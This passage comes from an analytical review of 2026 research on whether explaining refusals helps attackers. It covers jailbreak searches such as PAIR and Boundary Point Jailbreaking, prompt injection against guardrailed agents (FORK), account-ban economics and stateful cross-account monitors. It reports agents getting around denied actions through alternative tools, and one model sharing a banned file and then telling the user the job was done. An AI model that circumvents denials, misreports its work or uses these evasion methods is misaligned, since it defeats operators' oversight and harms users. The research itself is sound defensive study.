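The same problem would affect any attempt to measure refusal messages this way. "I can't help with that" and "I can't give you this recipe because it includes walnuts" both show with certainty that the request failed. If the measurement covers only whether that request succeeded, both refusals leak the same number of bits, and the explanation adds none.

Other researchers have nevertheless adopted the measure. *Spore* (2026) uses it to rate an attack that extracts private data, with 1.5 bits per query as the reference value for a heavy leak. The measure suits private data better than jailbreaks, because each reply can reveal another part of the hidden text.

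Kaneko and Baldwin counted a jailbreak whenever OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the reply as harmful, which also makes the results less certain. Wan and colleagues found that such a filter also flags refusals that mention bombs or weapons, so some of the counted successes may be refusals. If the filter also checked the model's reasoning, it could have flagged a refusal even more easily when the model discussed the danger at length first. The other two goals had a stricter test, which required the recovered text to score at least 0.80 for similarity with the original.

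Kaneko and Baldwin also varied the randomness of the target's replies without showing the attacker anything extra. When replies were less random, they leaked fewer measured bits and attacks took more queries. MBZUAI presents randomness as a setting that operators can lower if they accept more repetitive and sometimes duller answers. But less randomness would also slow an attacker that learned nothing from the replies, because repeating a failed request would be less likely to produce a lucky answer.

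### Why visible reasoning is not an explanation

An explanatory refusal and a reasoning trace (the text of a model's visible reasoning) can both show why a model declined. But the trace can contain much more, including material the model leaves out of its answer. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) examined 629 runs in which reasoning models leaked sensitive values. The value appeared only in the reasoning in 20.8% of them, in both the reasoning and the answer in 11.4%, and only in the answer in the rest. An attacker who can read the trace may therefore find the target information there, without needing feedback on how to change the request.

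An explanatory refusal is normally a sentence or two, written for the user after the model has decided to decline. An operator can limit it to naming a category or rule, and it needn't contain any of the forbidden material.

Asking a target to show its reasoning can also change its behaviour. To get reasoning from gpt-4o-mini and the OLMo 2 models, Kaneko and Baldwin told them to think step by step. That instruction might have made the models easier or harder to jailbreak even if the attacker had never seen the reasoning. The drop to a few dozen queries is a result about reasoning traces, and it can't be used to estimate how much a one-line explanation would help the attacker.

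### Remembering why an attempt failed

*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing refusal explanations, because in one version of its attack the attacker gets a written reason for each failure.

The attack is a conversation in which the target would normally see all the earlier turns. After each reply, a judge gives a risk score from 0 to 100, decides whether the attack has succeeded and writes a short explanation. If the score doesn't beat the best so far, the program deletes the exchange from the history it sends to the target. It can do this because, with this kind of access, the user's software supplies that history each time. The target then has no record of having refused, but the attacker keeps a short summary of what it tried and why it failed. After ten deletions, the program accepts the next turn whatever its score.

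Novikova and colleagues compared this full version with three reduced ones. Each run allowed at most 20 queries, and an attack counted as a success if any of five runs succeeded. The table also gives the average number of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) used per task.

| What happens after a failed attempt | Success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Target forgets it, attacker keeps a compact summary | 51.1% | 6,092 |
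| Target forgets it, attacker gets the judge's explanation | 48.3% | 6,277 |
| Target and attacker both forget it | 36.1% | 7,570 |
| Attacker keeps a summary, but the target still sees the attempt | 35.6% | 6,201 |

Giving the attacker an explanation of each failure raised the success rate by about 12 points over giving it no record. Replacing the explanations with a compact summary added less than 3 points more. Novikova and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the attacker having a record of its failures, but it was just as important that the target couldn't see its own earlier refusals. When it could, an attacker with a full summary did no better than one with no record. PAIR meets this condition by default, since its target receives each attempt without the earlier ones.

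Some of the 12 points must come from knowing that an attempt failed rather than from knowing why, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The attacker with no record had lost the whole exchange, so it could easily try much the same thing again. Novikova and colleagues suspect that it did, which would fit its higher token use. A list of failed attempts might have prevented much of this repetition, but they did not test a version that kept the attempts without the reasons. The 12 points therefore don't measure the value of an explanation over a fixed refusal, because an attacker that receives a fixed refusal still knows what it tried and that it failed.

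The samples are also small. Each success rate is the unweighted average of two results, one from 15 tasks against Llama 3 8B and one from 90 tasks against GPT-4o. One extra success among the 15 tasks raises the average by 3.3 points, which is more than the gap between the summary and the explanations. The larger gap is more reliable, but three extra successes among the 15 tasks and four among the 90 would produce it.

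### Explanations the attacker makes for itself

The written reasons in this experiment came from the attacker's own judge, not the target, and no operator can switch that judge off. An attacker can therefore get some of the reasons missing from a fixed refusal by asking a language model why the attempt probably failed.

The judge in this study did depend on the target's words, however. It saw the attacker's goal and the target's reply, but not the attempt that led to the reply. It could explain what the reply lacked or how the target had declined, but a fixed refusal would have given it little information beyond the fact that the target refused. The model that writes the compact summary also sees the attempt, so it has more to work with. Because the targets wrote their own replies, the study can't show how good the attacker's explanations would be if every refusal were identical.

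Some attacks fail without a refusal. In one run against GPT-4o, the attacker was meant to elicit extremist propaganda but began so cautiously that the conversation drifted to Spanish cooking and Swedish folk music. By the tenth turn, GPT-4o was drafting an appeal to preserve the nyckelharpa, a Swedish stringed instrument, and the judge's risk score was still zero. Novikova and colleagues explain that the attacker's summary recorded each change of subject as progress and no longer tracked the original goal. So an attacker that writes its own account of a failure can also be misled by that account, even when the target responds straightforwardly.

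### A score that works as a threshold

The judge's risk score was much less useful than its written explanations might suggest. Many searches assume that a higher-scoring reply is closer to success, so Novikova and colleagues checked how often attacks later succeeded after reaching each score. On the 90-task set, attacks that left the lowest band, 0 to 20, were two to five times as likely to succeed later, but higher scores beyond that added little. In most combinations of task set and target, attacks that had reached 80 to 100 without succeeding were less likely than average to succeed later.

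A standard measure of such a score is how often it ranks a turn that leads to success above one that doesn't, where 50% is chance. The risk score reached between 59% and 70% on the 90-task set and about 50% on the 15-task set. It usually indicated that the target had begun to engage with the task, but not how much further the attack had to go.

This is partly because the search keeps a new turn only if it beats the best score so far. Once an attack scores 90 without succeeding, the search rejects nearly every new turn until its retries run out. Attacks stuck in the top band later succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those whose best score was between 40 and 60. A search that didn't require ever-higher scores might do better, but Novikova and colleagues leave this to future work.

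If the pattern holds for other judges, a score from 0 to 100 may give a search little more information than a yes-or-no label for whether the target has started to engage. The main source of ideas about what to change would then be the text of the reply, or a description of it.

### Newer models and stricter judges

All six targets in the wider study by Novikova and colleagues were 2024 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and both attacking models date from early that year. A stronger attacker might make better use of an explanation, but it might also depend on the explanation less, because it could infer the reason without it.

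Feedback-driven attacks still succeed against newer models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. An adaptive search that developed several lines of attempts at once succeeded on 8.5% of the requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. A one-shot attack without feedback succeeded on 3.0%, 0.4% and 7.6%, respectively. The adaptive search also had more attempts and used a different method, so these gaps can't be attributed to feedback alone. Its successes usually took only one or two rounds of refinement, which leaves few refusals that an explanation could make more useful to the attacker.

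Franco's results are also a reason for caution about the success rates in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, where a single judge both steers the attack and decides whether it succeeded. Franco had a separate panel of five models recheck every success reported by the judge inside the attack, and counted a success only if at least four agreed. Against Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of PAIR's reported successes. An attacker that reads its judge's explanations may partly be learning to satisfy that judge, and a single-judge experiment would count this as better jailbreaking.

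These experiments are strong evidence that feedback is of some use to an attacker, but none of them varies the wording of the refusals. Kaneko and Baldwin's PAIR attacker read the target's refusals at every level of disclosure, and the targets in *Reject, Remember, Retry* replied in their own words in every version. Measuring what an explanation adds requires giving the same attacker fixed refusals in some runs and explanatory ones in others, as *FORK* does.

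## A direct comparison of fixed and explanatory refusals

*FORK*, by Hieu Man and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs and the University of Oregon, made this comparison using AI agents rather than chatbots. Each agent works for a user whose identity the platform has verified. A second language model acts as a guardrail and checks every action the agent proposes. When it rejects an action, it adds a message to the task record so that the agent can try something else, but the attacker can read that record too.

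The attacker tries to make the agent do something the user never asked for. It can alter the user's messages to the agent and the results that tools return. It sees the actions the agent carries out, the tool results and the rejection messages, but not the guardrail's private reasoning. The guardrail receives the user's original request through a channel the attacker can't tamper with, so it can compare each action with that request.

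Strictly speaking, this is prompt injection rather than jailbreaking, but the attacker runs the same loop of attempt, reply and new attempt.

### One rejected payment, three messages

Man and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rent payment. A user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment to match. The notice raises the rent by €100, but the attacker has added a sentence giving a new account for the payments. The agent proposes to raise the payment from €1,100 to €1,200 and send it to the new account, and the guardrail rejects the proposal.

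With a fixed refusal, the agent receives only "This request can't be completed as-is" and gives up on the whole task. The attacker learns only that the call failed, but the user's rent payment is now too low.

An explanatory refusal could state the rule behind the decision. In the example, the rule is that the recipient of a recurring payment must appear in at least two transaction records, but the new account appears only in the notice. The agent then looks for a second record, and the attacker supplies a forged one.

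The third message is the kind that Man and colleagues want their own guardrail, also called FORK, to write. It identifies the existing rent payment and adds that the request "covers changing its amount, not its recipient". The agent can then raise the amount without changing the account. This is also an explanatory refusal, and it names the recipient as the objectionable element. But it gives the attacker no condition to meet, because a forged record can't change what the user originally asked for.

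Man and colleagues also ran the rent task five times with each kind of guardrail. The agent never completed the rent increase after a fixed refusal, but completed it in four of the five runs with FORK. The two runs they print in full are not directly comparable because the agent had made different mistakes. In the run with the fixed refusal, it had chosen the right payment but the wrong amount and recipient. In the run with FORK, it had tried to change the user's Spotify subscription, so the message only had to identify the rent payment.

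### What the explanation cost and what it gained

To measure how the refusal messages compare, Man and colleagues built FORK-World, a benchmark of 677 scenarios adapted from published ones. The comparison covers only the 474 scenarios in which an attacker interferes with an honest user's task. The attacker makes five independent attempts at each scenario, and the scenario counts as a successful attack if any attempt succeeds.

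| Guardrail | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Fixed refusal | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Explanatory refusal | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| FORK after training | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |

With explanatory refusals, the attacker succeeded in about 43 more of the 474 scenarios than with fixed refusals, and users completed about seven more tasks.

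If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference in attack success would be about 3.1 points. The gap of 9.0 points is nearly three times that, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 15 points. Using the same scenarios for both guardrails should make the comparison more precise, but many scenarios resemble each other, which makes it less precise. Most of FORK-World comes from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark that builds 949 cases from 97 user tasks, as Ma, Hariri and colleagues report in *MetaPermit* (2026). The increase in attack success is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The gain of 1.5 points in completed tasks is half its standard error, so the true gain could easily be zero.

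The explanatory refusals in this test were already cautious. The guardrail was instructed to describe a problem that others could check, keep its detection method and rules private, and never suggest a step that an attacker could satisfy merely by claiming something. The message about two transaction records would have broken these instructions. None of the guardrails that Man and colleagues compared simply named the rule, and one that did might lose more than 9 points. The guardrail may also have followed its instructions poorly, since it ran on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model.

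Success within five attempts is a crude measure of how much an explanation speeds up a search. If every scenario had the same chance of success on every attempt, that chance would have risen from 7.0% to 9.5%, and the average number of attempts needed would have fallen from about 14 to about 11. Real scenarios vary a lot in difficulty, so these figures are only a rough guide. The attacker also began each attempt afresh, so it could use a refusal later in the same attempt but not in the next one. A search with a longer memory might gain more from explanations.

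### Explanations that the attacker never reads

Man and colleagues also ran the same two guardrails on AgentDojo itself, which replays prepared attacks, so no attacker reads the refusals. Attack success still rose from 1.2% with fixed refusals to 2.7% with explanatory ones. If they used all 949 cases, that is roughly 11 successes against 26, a bigger difference than chance would usually produce. Part of the 9-point gap on FORK-World may therefore not come from the attacker reading the refusals.

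It is hard to say how large that part is, because the answer depends on how the effect is measured. Man and colleagues point out that the rise was much smaller on AgentDojo, where nobody read the messages, and conclude that attackers who can read the messages gain more from them than agents do. This looks right in percentage points. But explanations multiplied the odds of a successful attack (the ratio of successes to failures) by about 2.3 on AgentDojo and about 1.5 on FORK-World, so the effect was larger on AgentDojo by this measure.

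The two benchmarks also differ in many other ways. With no guardrail, and so no guardrail messages, attack success against an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.1% on AgentDojo and 66.3% on FORK-World. A cleaner control would keep FORK-World's attacker and show the explanations only to the agent. Man and colleagues hid the messages from the attacker in one training run, but not in the test that followed.

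An explanation can help an attacker who never reads it, because the agent reads it. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, studied this without an attacker. They simulated 43 tasks in which the software running an agent denies one action although another tool could produce the same result. Every denial stated the policy, and some also included a sentence suggesting another tool, like the recovery advice developers write for tools that have broken down. Adding that sentence raised the share of runs in which the agent still produced the forbidden result from 3–30% to 46–100% in seven of the nine models tested, and hardly changed it in the other two.

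In a smaller test with real software, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini was banned from sharing a customer file. It never shared the file in ten runs without the advice, but shared it in nine of ten runs with the advice. It used a tool that neither the advice nor the ban had mentioned, then told the user the job was done.

Every denial stated the policy, so stating it can't explain the change. The suggestion that the goal was still within reach made the difference. FORK's explanatory refusals are supposed to help the agent recover, so they might also encourage an agent that has already accepted a planted instruction to look for another way to carry it out. This explanation of the AgentDojo results is a guess, but it is consistent with the numbers.

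### What honest users gain from an explanation

An explanation that only gives the reason seems to help agents rather little. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared a guardrail that names the violated rule and adds a hint with one that only reports that it blocked the call. The agents handled simulated customer-service tasks, with no attacker. With the fuller message, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and agents later carried out 9.1% of the actions that the guardrail had first denied, up from 5.5%. But the share of tasks they completed rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.13).

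The agents therefore wasted fewer calls but finished few extra tasks. Sankar and colleagues also tested the guardrail against prompt injection, but only with the fuller message, so they did not measure how much naming the rule helps an attacker.

*MENTOR* (2026) describes one reason agents may not benefit from explained refusals. An earlier guardrail explained each rejection but kept no record of the calls it had blocked, and agents often repeated the same call and received the same explanation. MENTOR instead suggests an exact call that the rules would allow, which may be a corrected version of the blocked call or a step that must come before it.

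Ma and colleagues made a small comparison with attacks present, using 70 cases in which their guardrail rejects at least one call. Agents completed the user's task in 60.0% of cases when the message explained which condition had failed, 52.9% with a generic denial and 50.0% with no message. Attacks succeeded in two cases with no message and in none with either kind of message. These results look more favorable to explanations than those in *FORK*, but the attacks were prepared in advance and couldn't adapt to the messages. With only 70 cases, zero successes is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

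*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites earlier evidence that explanations improve chatbot users' impressions of a model's refusals. A user who has to act on the refusal may gain much more from an explanation. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) gives the example of someone who applies for a benefit and learns only one of three reasons for the denial. They may fix that problem, apply again and get another denial, losing time and money. The paper concludes that eligibility decisions should include every reason, or at least mention that there is more than one. It also warns that a full list of reasons for denying access to a computer system can help an adversary probe the rules.

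The trade-off depends on what share of the people who receive refusals are attackers. If attackers interfered with 1% of an agent's tasks and the differences on FORK-World held, switching from fixed to explanatory refusals would add about 61 completed tasks and nine successful attacks per 10,000 tasks. That could be a good exchange if the attacks create unwanted calendar entries, but a terrible one if they empty bank accounts. The estimate of 61 is very uncertain because it comes mostly from a 0.6-point difference in the completion rate for tasks without an attacker.

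### Training the messages against a reader

Man and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of explanations without the drawback by training the guardrail against an attacker that reads its messages. The training doesn't change any model's weights. The guardrail starts with its basic instructions and an empty library of written guidelines. It gradually adds some guidelines for deciding what to reject and others for wording the message. The attacker builds its own library.

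The two sides practised on 65 pairs of goals, each with a legitimate task and a harmful one in the same simulated world. Here the attacker did learn from earlier attempts, making five in a row at each harmful goal with the messages from previous ones in view. A program checked the state of the simulated world to determine what had happened, rather than relying on the agent's report.

After each round, a language model read the records and revised the guidelines. If an attack succeeded after a rejection, the model checked whether the decision or the message was at fault. If a legitimate task succeeded after a rejection, the message had probably been useful. The guardrail and the attacker took turns updating, four times each, and also faced older versions of each other so that fixing one weakness would not reopen another. Most of the improvement came early, and Man and colleagues kept the guidelines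 from the guardrail's second update.

With these guidelines, attack success on FORK-World was 31.1%, compared with 30.3% for fixed refusals. This difference is too small to distinguish from zero, but the standard error is large enough that the trained messages could still be raising attack success by several points. Completion under attack was 68.4%, almost 10 points higher than with fixed refusals, a difference of about three standard errors.

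Training had changed both the decisions and the messages, so better decisions might have hidden the harm done by the messages. To separate the two effects, Man and colleagues ran another test on the same 474 scenarios, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail.

| Decisions | Messages | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | Tool calls per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
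| Untrained | Fixed | 22.8% | 64.0% | 24.7 |
| Trained | Fixed | 22.6% | 60.1% | 25.8 |
| Trained | Trained | 22.1% | 86.1% | 19.0 |

The last two guardrails use the same guidelines for decisions and differ only in their messages. The trained messages raised completion by 26 points, far more than the 1.5 points from untrained explanations or the 2 points that Sankar and colleagues found from naming the rule. Attack success stayed about the same. This is the best evidence in *FORK* that an explanation can help the agent a great deal without noticeably helping the attacker.

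However, this test has no guardrail with untrained explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might write fairly safe messages from the basic instructions alone, in which case the training would explain less of the result. *FORK* shows that explanations raise attack success with one guardrail model and that trained explanations don't raise it with another. It doesn't compare fixed, untrained and trained messages while keeping the decisions the same.

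The training run in which the attacker couldn't see the messages gives some support to the idea that reading them mattered. When the resulting guardrail was tested against an attacker that could read them, attack success was 39.5%, about the same as with untrained explanations. But this guardrail also did worse on AgentDojo, where attack success was 3.2%, compared with 1.1% for the standard version. No attacker reads the messages there, so the change in training probably affected the guardrail's decisions too. Man and colleagues trained each variant only once, so some of these differences could come from chance variation between training runs, which the sampling errors above don't include.

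### What made a message safe

Man and colleagues define a safe message mostly in the basic instructions. Such a message should be based on the user's verified request or on facts already visible in the task record. It should not reveal a threshold, a list of approved items or a condition that would allow the action. It also should not ask the agent to get confirmation, because an attacker can forge one. If no safe correction exists, the message should only say that the agent can't complete the action.

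FORK's message about the rent follows this pattern. It includes the amount and account number of the existing payment, which would be a leak in many other settings. Here the attacker can see the results of the agent's tools, so it has usually seen those details already. They remind the agent what it should be doing and add nothing the attacker could use. This agrees with the theory that an explanation shortens a search only if it reveals something the attacker didn't know and can change.

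In another published run, a user wants information about flights and rental cars, and the attacker wants the agent to create a calendar entry. FORK refuses with the explanation that the original request covered only the flights and the car. The attacker then repeats its demand as though the user had just made it. The explanation doesn't help the attacker, because the guardrail considers only the protected request and rejects the entry again.

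The untrained guardrail had the same basic instructions, and its explanations still raised attack success. The training added guidelines for particular situations, including rejections based on a confidential list, such as approved payment destinations. The guardrail may say that the proposed destination is not on the list, but it should not name or count the entries, or confirm or deny any other candidate. A long series of such answers could reveal the list by elimination, even if no single answer reveals much.

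Rewording the refusal can't close this leak completely, because the guardrail still has to accept or reject each destination the agent proposes. Chinaei's *Causality Laundering* (2026) makes a similar point about access to data. If an agent tries to read a protected file, a permissions message reveals that the file exists. A stated reason can also reveal what kind of sensitive information the file contains. A fixed refusal would hide the file's existence only if the agent received the same message for files that don't exist.

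Lian and colleagues recommend leaving all recovery advice out of denials. When they removed the advice from denials and kept it for real technical faults, the share of high-risk denials that agents got around fell from 63% to 18%, and agents recovered from real faults about as often as before. The removed advice had suggested another way to reach the forbidden result. FORK's correction instead sends the agent to a different result, which the user had requested, so the recommendation does not necessarily contradict the success of FORK's messages.

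An explanation also does less harm when the decision behind it is enforced against later attempts. Lian and colleagues tested a defence that records each forbidden result and blocks every later attempt to produce it with any tool. Agents never got around this defence's denials, even when they contained the advice. However, the defence had to block a further attempt in 61% of denied runs when the denials contained the advice, compared with 15% when they contained none. In these simulations the defence could recognise the forbidden result perfectly, which is much harder in real systems. FORK has a learned guideline with the same purpose, under which the guardrail should keep rejecting an outcome when it comes back in a different form.

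### Why chat may be different

FORK's messages are safe largely because an honest user made the request and the attacker can't alter it. The guardrail can refer the agent back to that request, and the attacker gains little from seeing it again. In a chatbot jailbreak, the attacker writes the request and reads the refusal, so any hint about how to repair the request goes to the attacker. The chatbot also usually can't check a person's stated purpose.

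Explanations may also do less harm in chat. Some of the extra attacks in *FORK* may have succeeded because the agent followed a helpful message towards the wrong goal. If a separate guardrail sends its refusal only to the user, the chatbot never reads it and can't be misled this way.

The remaining 203 scenarios in FORK-World are closer to a jailbreak, because the attacker is the user and every request is harmful. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail, FORK's attack success rate in these scenarios was between 23.5% and 34.6%, depending on the agent, compared with 6.3% to 22.1% in the scenarios with an honest user. The tasks also differ, so the lack of an honest request may not explain the whole gap. Man and colleagues did not compare fixed and explanatory refusals in the 203 scenarios.

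## Searches told only whether a request was blocked

The attacker in *FORK* succeeded in about 30% of scenarios even when all refusals were identical. A fixed refusal hides why a request was blocked, but an attacker can usually tell that it was blocked. The search therefore still gets one bit of feedback per query, and several experiments from 2026 measure how well it can perform with only that bit.

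Uniform refusals seem to hurt some searches. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) compared 11 attacks with a limit of 100 queries per goal. One attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, which chooses its next strategy based on the target's last reply, succeeded on 92.0% and 89.5% of goals against two Llama 3.1 models, but on only 38.5% and 16.0% against OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models. *Fair ASR* suggests that the gpt-oss models' very uniform refusals may have given the attack too little information.

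The gpt-oss models could also be harder to jailbreak. Best-of-N, which doesn't use the wording of replies, also did worse against them, but its drop was much smaller, from 96.0% and 93.0% to 92.0% and 71.0%. That makes the suggestion plausible, though a proper test would change the refusals and keep the model the same.

### One bit against two leading classifiers

Some automated searches don't use the wording of a refusal at all. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* introduced a search that sees only whether a classifier blocked each query. The institute, a government body that tests AI models and their safeguards, ran the search against two of the strongest classifiers in use. These were Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which people had fully broken only once in more than 3,700 hours of attacks, and the classifier that checks requests to OpenAI's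 GPT-5.

The search got past both. The institute scored the answers to harmful biology questions by checking them for specific technical details.

| Classifier | Queries | Cost | Average score | Best score in 50 tries per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5 input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The average score against Constitutional Classifiers rose from 0% before the search to 68% after it, with some basic prompting added. Both jailbreaks also worked on questions that the search had not used, so an attacker could reuse the result of the 660,000 queries many times.

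According to the UK AI Security Institute, most earlier automated attacks can't work against classifiers like these because the attacks need confidence scores, internal access to the model or written feedback. When a classifier blocks every attempt, the results don't show whether the latest change was an improvement. Random search failed completely, even against basic classifiers, so the number of attempts alone can't explain why the institute's method succeeded.

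The result covers only the classifiers. The institute used a simple jailbreak that people had found by hand to get past the refusals of the model behind them, and it describes such jailbreaks as much easier to develop. The low cost also doesn't reflect the expertise required. The method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with the institute's help. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added defences against it.

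*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, credits the method with starting a new era of easier jailbreak discovery. It cites as evidence a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked across many requests, which the institute found within six hours in April 2026. But CNAS doesn't say the institute used one-bit feedback, so the jailbreak may have little to do with this kind of search.

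Still, the February result shows that a capable attacker may get through even when an operator removes every explanation from its refusals. A fixed refusal can, however, make the search longer.

### Why blocked queries matter more than the price

The 660,000 queries cost $330, or a twentieth of a cent each, which would deter almost nobody. The number of queries is a bigger obstacle. CNAS cites a round of testing in which people made 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's defences in about 1,700 hours. At that pace, 660,000 attempts would take about 5,700 hours. A program can send them much faster, but it then has to avoid being stopped by the operator.

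The institute didn't have this problem, because the companies had exempted its accounts from bans. It expects that an ordinary account would probably be banned after repeated blocks. The peer-reviewed paper on the method, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, acknowledges that the search causes a relatively large number of blocks. A one-bit search can't avoid blocks altogether, because it gets information only from queries that might be blocked or might pass.

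Suppose an operator blocks half of the 660,000 queries and bans an account after ten blocks. Both numbers are invented, and the real ones could be very different. The attacker would need 33,000 accounts. If each cost $10 to set up, they would cost $330,000 in total, a thousand times as much as the queries. An explanation that halved the search would then save the attacker $165 in query fees and $165,000 in accounts. So the harm an explanation does may depend mostly on how hard it is to open a new account.

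Exempting testers from bans is reasonable, as long as the developer later accounts for the time bans would have added. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could do this. Banning testers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. Instead, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to the time they have spent. A separate team estimates the right penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

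In the invented example, a ten-minute penalty per ban would add 5,500 hours to the search, or nearly three years of full-time work. That would stop most novices with less than $30,000 to spend, the group that mainly concerns Clymer and colleagues. Their hypothetical developer also updates its classifiers every 24 hours with newly discovered jailbreaks. At one query per second, 660,000 queries take more than seven days, so the classifiers could change several times before the search finished.

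Better-funded attackers can get large numbers of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Their aim was distillation, training one model on another's answers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and new accounts replaced banned ones.

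That works out at about 670 exchanges per account. Accounts in a jailbreak search would probably not last as long, because a jailbreak search keeps setting off the classifier, while distillation requests can look harmless one by one. But the case shows that a large organisation could conceivably use 33,000 accounts. Anthropic traced the accounts partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Banning accounts one at a time had not been enough, and it has built tools to detect groups of accounts that act together.

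### PAIR without the refusals

Sabolić and colleagues also measured one-bit search. They used PAIR, in which a language model normally reads the target's replies and revises its attempts, but told it only whether each query was blocked or allowed. For each goal, PAIR could make 400 separate series of 24 attempts, or 9,600 queries. The target was a classifier built by prompting gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, to judge each query on its own.

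PAIR succeeded on 80% of the 35 goals, even though Sabolić and colleagues had picked goals that are hard for the institute's method. Their version of the institute's method, with 250,000 queries per goal, succeeded on 77%. PAIR's result is surprising because its design should make it depend more than most methods on what a refusal contains. With enough attempts, it could work without any of that content.

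The difference between 9,600 queries and the 10 to 24 that PAIR originally needed per success doesn't show the effect of the missing text, because the targets were also different. The original PAIR attacked chatbots from 2023 that were protected only by their own training, while the 9,600-query attack was against a separate classifier made from a 2026 model. In *Fair ASR*, PAIR's success rate within 100 queries ranged from 30.5% to 79.5% depending on the target, with the same attacking model and the same judge.

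The two studies also count different things. The original figures are averages over successful searches, while 9,600 is a limit that many searches may not have approached. Chao and colleagues counted a search as successful only if it produced a harmful answer, whereas Sabolić and colleagues counted it as successful if the classifier let the harmful request through, and did not check what a model would have answered. To find out how many queries the refusal text saves, someone would have to run PAIR against the same classifier with and without that text.

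PAIR could have reached an 80% success rate without learning anything from its one bit of feedback. If each attempt had an independent chance of about one in 6,000, a search that learned nothing would succeed about 80% of the time within 9,600 attempts.

Work on a different kind of attack gives clearer evidence that it helps an attacker to know whether a request was blocked. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied attackers who split a forbidden task into requests that each look acceptable and then combine the answers. An attacker that adapted to which requests were blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that followed a fixed plan. Splitting a task differs from rewording a request, so the gap may not be the same size in jailbreak searches.

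### Judging queries as a group

A stateful defence evaluates each query together with earlier ones, so it can detect that it has just blocked forty versions of the same request, which a classifier that evaluates every query separately can't do. Computer scientists first proposed such defences for image classifiers, where an attacker's pictures are nearly identical and ordinary users rarely send long runs of near-copies. Text is harder to defend this way because an attacker can reword a request freely, and thousands of honest people may ask a chatbot much the same question.

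The defence that Sabolić and colleagues tested still checks each query with an ordinary classifier. It also passes the query to an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The defence compares the new list with the average list for each existing group of queries. If an average is close enough, the query joins that group, and otherwise it starts a new one.

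Once a group has five members, a second language model reads a sample of them, starting with any that the ordinary classifier blocked, and decides whether the group as a whole looks like an attack. If it does, the defence permanently blocks the group, including every later query that falls into it.

Suppose the school kitchen's recipe assistant had such a defence. A cook asks for carrot cake with walnuts, then with pecans, then with almond flour, and so on. The fifth request triggers the second model to review all five, and it flags them as an attempt to get around the ban on nuts. When the cook then asks for plain carrot cake, the assistant refuses that too. Earlier, it would have agreed, and the cook would have learned that the nuts were the problem.

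A stateful defence removes even the last bit of information from a refusal, which is informative only if the request might have been allowed. Once the defence has blocked a group of similar queries, any further query like them is certain to be refused, so the refusal contains zero bits. Even a very strict filter doesn't quite reduce the information to zero, because it lets an occasional query through.

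The defence cut the success rate of the institute's method from 77% to 0% and PAIR's from 80% to 9%, or three goals out of 35. On every goal, the institute's method had its groups blocked within a few queries, before it had collected much feedback. The defence also stopped Best-of-N, because a permanent block prevents any later attempt from succeeding by luck. With only 35 goals, an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

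These figures apply only to searches that were not adapted to the defence. When Sabolić and colleagues adapted the attacks to it, success rose again to as much as 100%.

### Monitoring across accounts

The defence in that study grouped queries by their content alone and had no information about accounts. Opening a new account therefore doesn't give the attacker a fresh start, though it would if the operator relied only on bans.

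Sabolić and colleagues took the design from *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitor built to catch cyberattacks that an attacker splits among many accounts. Six people then spent two months trying to get past the monitor, making more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. Brown and colleagues were surprised that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks. It did so because people reused variants of an attack after switching to a new ID. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but within a single conversation the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

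In the main test, Brown and colleagues hid cyberattacks, split into parts, among honest conversations and compared their monitor with one that checks each conversation separately.

| Honest conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Honest conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
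| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The monitor that works across accounts is better in both settings, but neither monitor does well when attacks are rarer, and on a popular service they could be much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. The measure of success is also generous, because an attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, and earlier ones may already have gone through. But the monitor added almost no delay to about 99% of requests, because it rarely calls on the language model that compares conversations.

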